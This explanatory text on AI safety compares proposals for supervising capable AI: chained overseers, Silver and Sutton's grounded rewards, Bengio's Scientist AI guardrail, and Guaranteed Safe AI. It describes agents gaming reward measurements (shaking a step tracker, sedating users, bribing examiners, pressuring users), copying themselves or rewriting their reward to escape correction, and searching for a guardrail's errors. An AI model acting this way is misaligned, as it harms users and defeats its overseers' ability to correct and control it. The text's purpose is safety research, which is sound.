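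Using a chain of overseers is like repeatedly correcting a world model, as in the humanoid project. Small steps help in both cases because an overseer or a model is most reliable close to what it already handles well. Burns and colleagues found that on chess puzzles, passing labels from the smallest model to the largest through two models of intermediate size worked better than passing them directly. The same approach helped only slightly on language benchmarks and not at all on chatbot preferences.

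In the humanoid project, corrections came from camera recordings of the real box, which could expose the world model's errors because they did not depend on it. A chain of overseers has no such independent evidence, because each new overseer learns from the judgments of the one before it. If one overseer approves a plan that swaps the diamond, the next may learn that such plans are safe.

If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success and the failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. Without a separate measurement, a failed chain could look the same as a successful one. The failures may not be independent, since an overseer can inherit the blind spots of the one that trained it. In the experiments, researchers could always check the result another way, because chess puzzles have known solutions and Mafia players have assigned roles.

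The analogy works better when an independent measurement exists but is too expensive to use every time. An engineer could take apart a random sample of the cabinets the overseers approved and look for cracked runners. If none of 100 sampled cabinets had cracks, the true rate would probably be below about 3%. This would test the overseers much as real trials test a simulator, and developers could repeat it at every step of the chain. The test works only if the robot cannot influence which cabinets the engineer opens and the engineer can recognize the damage.

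## Proposals to make a world model the supervisor of advanced AI

A chain of overseers can fail without anyone noticing unless there is independent evidence of the failure. Three proposals for supervising very capable AI would draw that evidence from different sources: measurements of what an agent's actions caused, a predictor that has no incentive to deceive, and mathematical proofs about an explicit model of the world.

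### Rewards from measured consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human ratings limit what an AI agent can learn. Experts who rate a plan before anyone carries it out will mark down a good strategy if they don't see its merits, so training never reinforces it. The paper instead proposes *grounded rewards*, which are based on measurements of what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant's rewards could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could depend on exam results.

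People can still supply some of the measurements. For example, someone who eats a cake can report whether it was tasty, which an expert judging the recipe can only predict. RLHS also distinguishes observing a consequence from predicting it, but it simulates the consequence, whereas here it actually happens.

In this proposal, the world model helps the agent plan. A health assistant might predict how recommending a gym or a podcast would change the user's sleep and heart rate, then recommend whichever looks better. Later measurements correct the model's mistakes. MuZero similarly planned with learned dynamics, while its wins and losses came from the real game. However, a goal like "improve my fitness" lacks the fixed score that a game has.

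Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network choose the score, in a process with two levels:

1. The user states a goal, and the network turns it into a formula that combines relevant measurements, such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
2. The agent trains to raise the value of that formula.
3. The user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network, which changes the formula.

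A little human feedback could then direct a lot of training. Silver and Sutton argue that this also makes mistakes correctable. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising the targets they set for each other when someone games them, and concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

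### Can people correct the reward in time?

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align reinforcement-learning agents, agrees that powerful future AI will learn from experience. But Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal doesn't solve the problem of choosing a reward, because an agent can raise any of these measurements in ways nobody wants. The agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their sleep, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam.

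Suppose the formula gives one point per 1,000 steps and one point per hour of sleep. A user who walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for 7 hours earns the agent 15 points. If a paint shaker makes the step counter register 100,000 steps, the total rises to 107. The user complains, and the network stops counting steps. The agent can then earn the most by sedating the user for 20 hours a day, and the user has to notice that too.

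Byrnes imagines the network choosing weights for 100 measurements. If every combination would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something harmful, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help. Byrnes calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". The user's satisfaction is also a measurement, and an agent could raise it by pressuring the user.

Developers currently deal with such problems by switching the system off, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while, but to fail once an agent can foresee the intervention and plan around it. An agent that plans ahead judges its options using a learned estimate of future reward, which the real reward corrects only after the agent has acted. If the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward, the correction comes too late.

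Silver's partial answer, in a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, is that if the system's overall goal is to support human well-being, signs of distress would lead it to choose a different combination of measurements. Silver adds that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research. The answer is reasonable for harm that people notice, report freely and can still reverse, but it doesn't deal with an agent that can influence the reports.

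Byrnes also considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. That would reduce the incentive to take control but also give up the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that the problem is worse for these agents than for language models because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. This objection seems weaker against Silver and Sutton, whose reward function is a neural network that could read the user's request. Byrnes replies that a learned reward changes how an agent games it but doesn't prevent the gaming. The experiments on learned reward models support this reply, since policies found flaws in almost all of them. But they don't establish that every possible reward is dangerous, a claim that rests on examples and on assuming an agent far better at manipulating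 people than those in the experiments.

Grounded rewards would help most where people can't judge an action but can measure its result. Even then, the agent must not be able to tamper with the measurement. The camera in the SmartVault example records real events, but its footage still appears to show the diamond after the thief has swapped it for glass.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

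Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build AI that has no motive to deceive. He argues that today's training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose, partly because the systems imitate people and partly because reinforcement learning rewards them for results. A climate model has no such goals, and its forecasts don't depend on how people will react to them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system built around a predictor that would share these properties, and Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it.

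The safety case for this predictor appears in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system has three stages:

1. **Label the data.** Most text becomes a record that someone made a claim, along with the source and date. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. A web page that says the Earth is flat becomes the true statement that a certain group said so.
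2. **Train the predictor.** Given a context x and a statement y, the predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. To explain why someone made a claim, it must also estimate whether the claim is true.
3. **Guard the output.** Separate code decides whether to release each answer, after asking the predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm.

The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, written Pₙ. It starts from a broad range of possible explanations of the world, favoring simple ones, and gives more weight to those that explain the n records in the dataset well. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its only objective is to match this target. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data or computing power is inadequate.

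Asking the predictor whether a statement is true, rather than what a person would say about it, is meant to make its knowledge accessible. The paper acknowledges that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words.

### Training without regard to consequences

If developers rewarded a predictor whenever its forecasts came true, it could learn to issue forecasts that make the world easier to predict. Bengio told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that, in the extreme, such a system might prefer a world without people.

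Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be *consequence-invariant*. Developers train a predictor on a fixed set of past records, and they can't reward it, or choose one version over another, because of what its answers would bring about. If they later observe the effects of its answers, they can add those observations to the dataset for a new predictor. A predictor trained this way can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

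The formal condition is a kind of symmetry in which training must treat two futures alike if they share the same past and the starting assumptions make them equally likely. For example, suppose a number moves up or down by one at random, and publishing a forecast nudges it. Swapping "up" and "down" gives an equally likely future, so a predictor that respects the symmetry can't use its forecasts to pull the number towards +5 from both sides. However, it could pull the number towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries exist, and the paper does not analyze how many there are in realistic cases.

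### The safety theorem

The guardrail compares the predicted chance of some harmful event H if the system releases an answer with the chance if it gives no answer. It measures the difference in *log-odds*, defined as ln(p/(1−p)) for a probability p. If releasing an answer raises the predicted chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. If the chance rises only to 0.2%, they rise by about 0.7. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks the first answer and releases the second.

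A predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit over the whole period of use. The theorem concerns the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The proof groups all possible predictors into bands by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a band. If at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

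The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, but showing that C and R are small is hard. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many errors that all serve the same plan. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

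The argument for a small C is that training gives no reward for reaching H. Bengio (2025) made a similar calculation for Go in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play wins about once in 10²⁰⁰ games. AlphaZero learned to win anyway because its training rewarded winning. Without such a reward, training would produce the dangerous predictors only by accident.

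This is a good argument that a predictor is unlikely to develop a secret plan for no reason. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ deserves much less weight because it assumes that errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't make this assumption. Neural networks make related errors. If 1% of predictors wrongly learned that a certain style of flattery is harmless, that one mistake could lead each of them to approve all 10,000 messages, and the share would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge in an appendix that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalizes.

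The safety case also depends on several other assumptions:

- Nobody has selected the data in order to steer the predictor towards harm.
- The training objective has the Bayesian posterior as its only optimum.
- The posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail. Many releases that each look acceptable can add up. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, together they would raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%.

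Bengio and colleagues describe the conditions a system would have to meet, but they don't give a finished design. Nobody can compute C or R for a real network. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not show that R is small. The guarantee also requires training from scratch. LawZero plans to test the method on small models and to fine-tune existing ones. Bengio hopes to show that fine-tuning improves honesty, though without the mathematical guarantee.

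### Rejecting actions or rewarding them

Developers could use an honest predictor as a *guardrail*, which checks the actions another AI agent proposes and blocks those that look too risky. They could also use it as a *reward*, which scores the agent's actions during training so that the agent learns to do whatever scores best. The same predictor could serve either purpose, but its mistakes matter much more when it is used as a reward.

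Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. If an agent proposes a single harmful action without knowing how the guardrail works, it has a 0.01% chance of getting through. If the agent tries 10,000 different harmful actions during training and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. With 50,000 tries, it is over 99%. A reward makes the search more efficient, because each score shows which changes bring the agent closer to approval. Once an action gets through, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

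The two uses can overlap. An agent that proposes a new plan after every rejection is also searching for the guardrail's mistakes, and if developers train the agent on past rejections, the guardrail becomes a reward. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a clever agent trained separately could find loopholes this way, and that an imperfect guardrail has no hope against a fully adversarial agent.

The safety theorem does not cover training an agent on the predictor's scores. It concerns harm from the predictor's own goals, and Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor within an agent. Such training would leave the predictor as honest as before, but it would select the agent for the consequences that the predictor expects, which is the pressure that the predictor's own training was designed to avoid. The paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

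### Honest mistakes and caution

An honest predictor can mislead an agent in two ways. It may not have had enough computing power to match the Bayesian posterior, or the posterior may be wrong because the data contained no evidence of some danger. The paper does not address harm from scattered honest mistakes, and it measures danger by the posterior's estimate. If nothing in the data suggests that a new material is toxic, the guardrail can approve its use, and the predictor would still count as safe under the theorem.

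Bengio and colleagues address the first kind of mistake with a result about overconfident answers, such as a predicted chance of harm below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%. If the predictor's answers converge to the posterior's as training continues, overconfident answers become vanishingly rare on the questions that come up in use, though some remain after any finite amount of training.

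An agent that optimizes against the predictor changes which questions the predictor is asked. Only one ordinary question in a million might get an overconfident answer, but an agent that has learned to seek out such questions might ask mostly those. The convergence assumption would then have to hold for the agent's questions, which is a much stronger requirement than holding for ordinary ones. Robometer's accuracy on ordinary attempts was misleading for the same reason. The exploitability theorem is another reason to expect trouble, because an imperfect world model almost always ranks some worse policy above a better one.

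The first part of Bengio's reply is that the system should estimate how far it can trust each answer and refuse to act when it is unsure. For example, if the predicted chance of harm is between 0.1% and 5% and the limit is 1%, the guardrail should reject the action. In the talk, Bengio argued that this caution is enough for safety even if the predictor sometimes withholds information it has, because its confident answers would be trustworthy given enough data and computing power.

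The second part is to train the agent and the guardrail together. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same neural network would serve as both, choosing actions as the agent and estimating harm as the guardrail. Developers could then stop optimizing the agent wherever the guardrail's estimate is uncertain. Bengio says similar mathematics gives guarantees for such an agent, but the published theorem covers only the predictor.

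Earlier experiments give reason to doubt that caution is enough. Uncertainty penalties did not protect against the model's confident errors, and a shared network could be wrong about an action and about its danger for the same reason. A true Bayesian posterior should do better. In the earlier example, four networks all wrongly predicted an open drawer. A posterior would also keep some weight on the explanation that a drawer opens only if the gripper touches it, unless the data ruled that out. Its prediction would therefore be less certain, and the guardrail could act on that uncertainty.

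The difficulty is approximating the posterior well enough. It cannot be calculated exactly for a model of the whole world, so training has to find the neglected explanations that matter. A poor approximation could be just as overconfident as the four networks.

Caution can also keep an agent from using strategies beyond human ability, because those are likely to be unfamiliar and an agent that avoids everything uncertain will mostly stick to familiar plans. Refusing to act can also be dangerous, as it would be for a surgical robot halfway through an operation, but the paper assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice.

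### Proofs about an explicit model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose replacing the predictor's verdict with a proof. Bengio is one of the authors. Their framework has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
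- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check

Suppose the specification is that a robot must never pull a drawer with more than 50 newtons of force. According to the world model, the real force is always within 10% of the force the robot commands. If the verifier proves that the robot never commands more than 45 newtons, the force can't exceed 49.5 newtons. The proof covers every situation in the model, including untested ones. Further training can't introduce an exception inside the model as long as developers also prove the new policy safe.

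But if the motor overshoots by 20% on a cold morning, the robot pulls with 54 newtons. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the motor was false. The main objection to the framework is that no proof can establish that a model matches the physical world. A search among provably safe policies can also favor those that benefit from the model's errors. Small errors add up over long tasks too, as in the simulation lemma, so a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step could make a proof about 100 steps useless.

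Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can allow for a range of possible outcomes wherever the facts are uncertain, so it doesn't have to be exact, and that scientists can inspect and test it as they would any other theory. In the drawer example, engineers could widen the motor's margin of error to 25%. The robot could then command no more than 40 newtons, and the proof would hold on the cold morning too. This is a good answer for machines that engineers understand well, but it is much harder to apply to an economy or a conversation, where a range wide enough to be reliable might include almost any outcome.

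The specification is a separate problem. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that writing a formula for harm is essentially impossible when people and society are involved. Scientist AI instead uses descriptions of harm in ordinary language, and is meant to become more cautious when a description has several plausible meanings. It can therefore be applied to many more tasks, but a probability from a neural network is a much weaker assurance than a proof.

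Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up this approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help model a particular application and check that other AI systems are safe to use in it. A model of one application, such as an energy grid, is far easier to test than a model of the whole world.

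### Measurements, honesty or a validated model

| Proposal | What judges the AI system | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded experience | Measurements of what happened | Measurements that reflect the real aim and that the agent can't manipulate |
| Scientist AI | Predicted probability of harm | An honest predictor that is also accurate on the actions an agent proposes |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | A proof that the system meets a specification | A validated model and a mathematical definition of acceptable effects |

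All three proposals need real-world data. Scientist AI learns from past measurements, and a model for Guaranteed Safe AI has to be tested against new ones. Only grounded experience has to wait for an agent's actions to have consequences before anyone can judge them, so it is the least suitable for actions that might cause irreversible damage. The other two can reject an action in advance, but they have to rely on a prediction.

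The robot that may have cracked a runner deep inside the cabinet is a hard case for all three proposals. A grounded reward would need a sensor on the runner, or someone would have to wait a year to see whether it gives way. Scientist AI could estimate the chance of a crack from what it has learned about wood and metal, but nobody could check that particular estimate without taking the cabinet apart. For a proof, engineers could pull spare runners in a laboratory until they crack, then limit the robot's force to well below that point. They would still have to assume the runner in the cabinet is as strong as the ones they tested.
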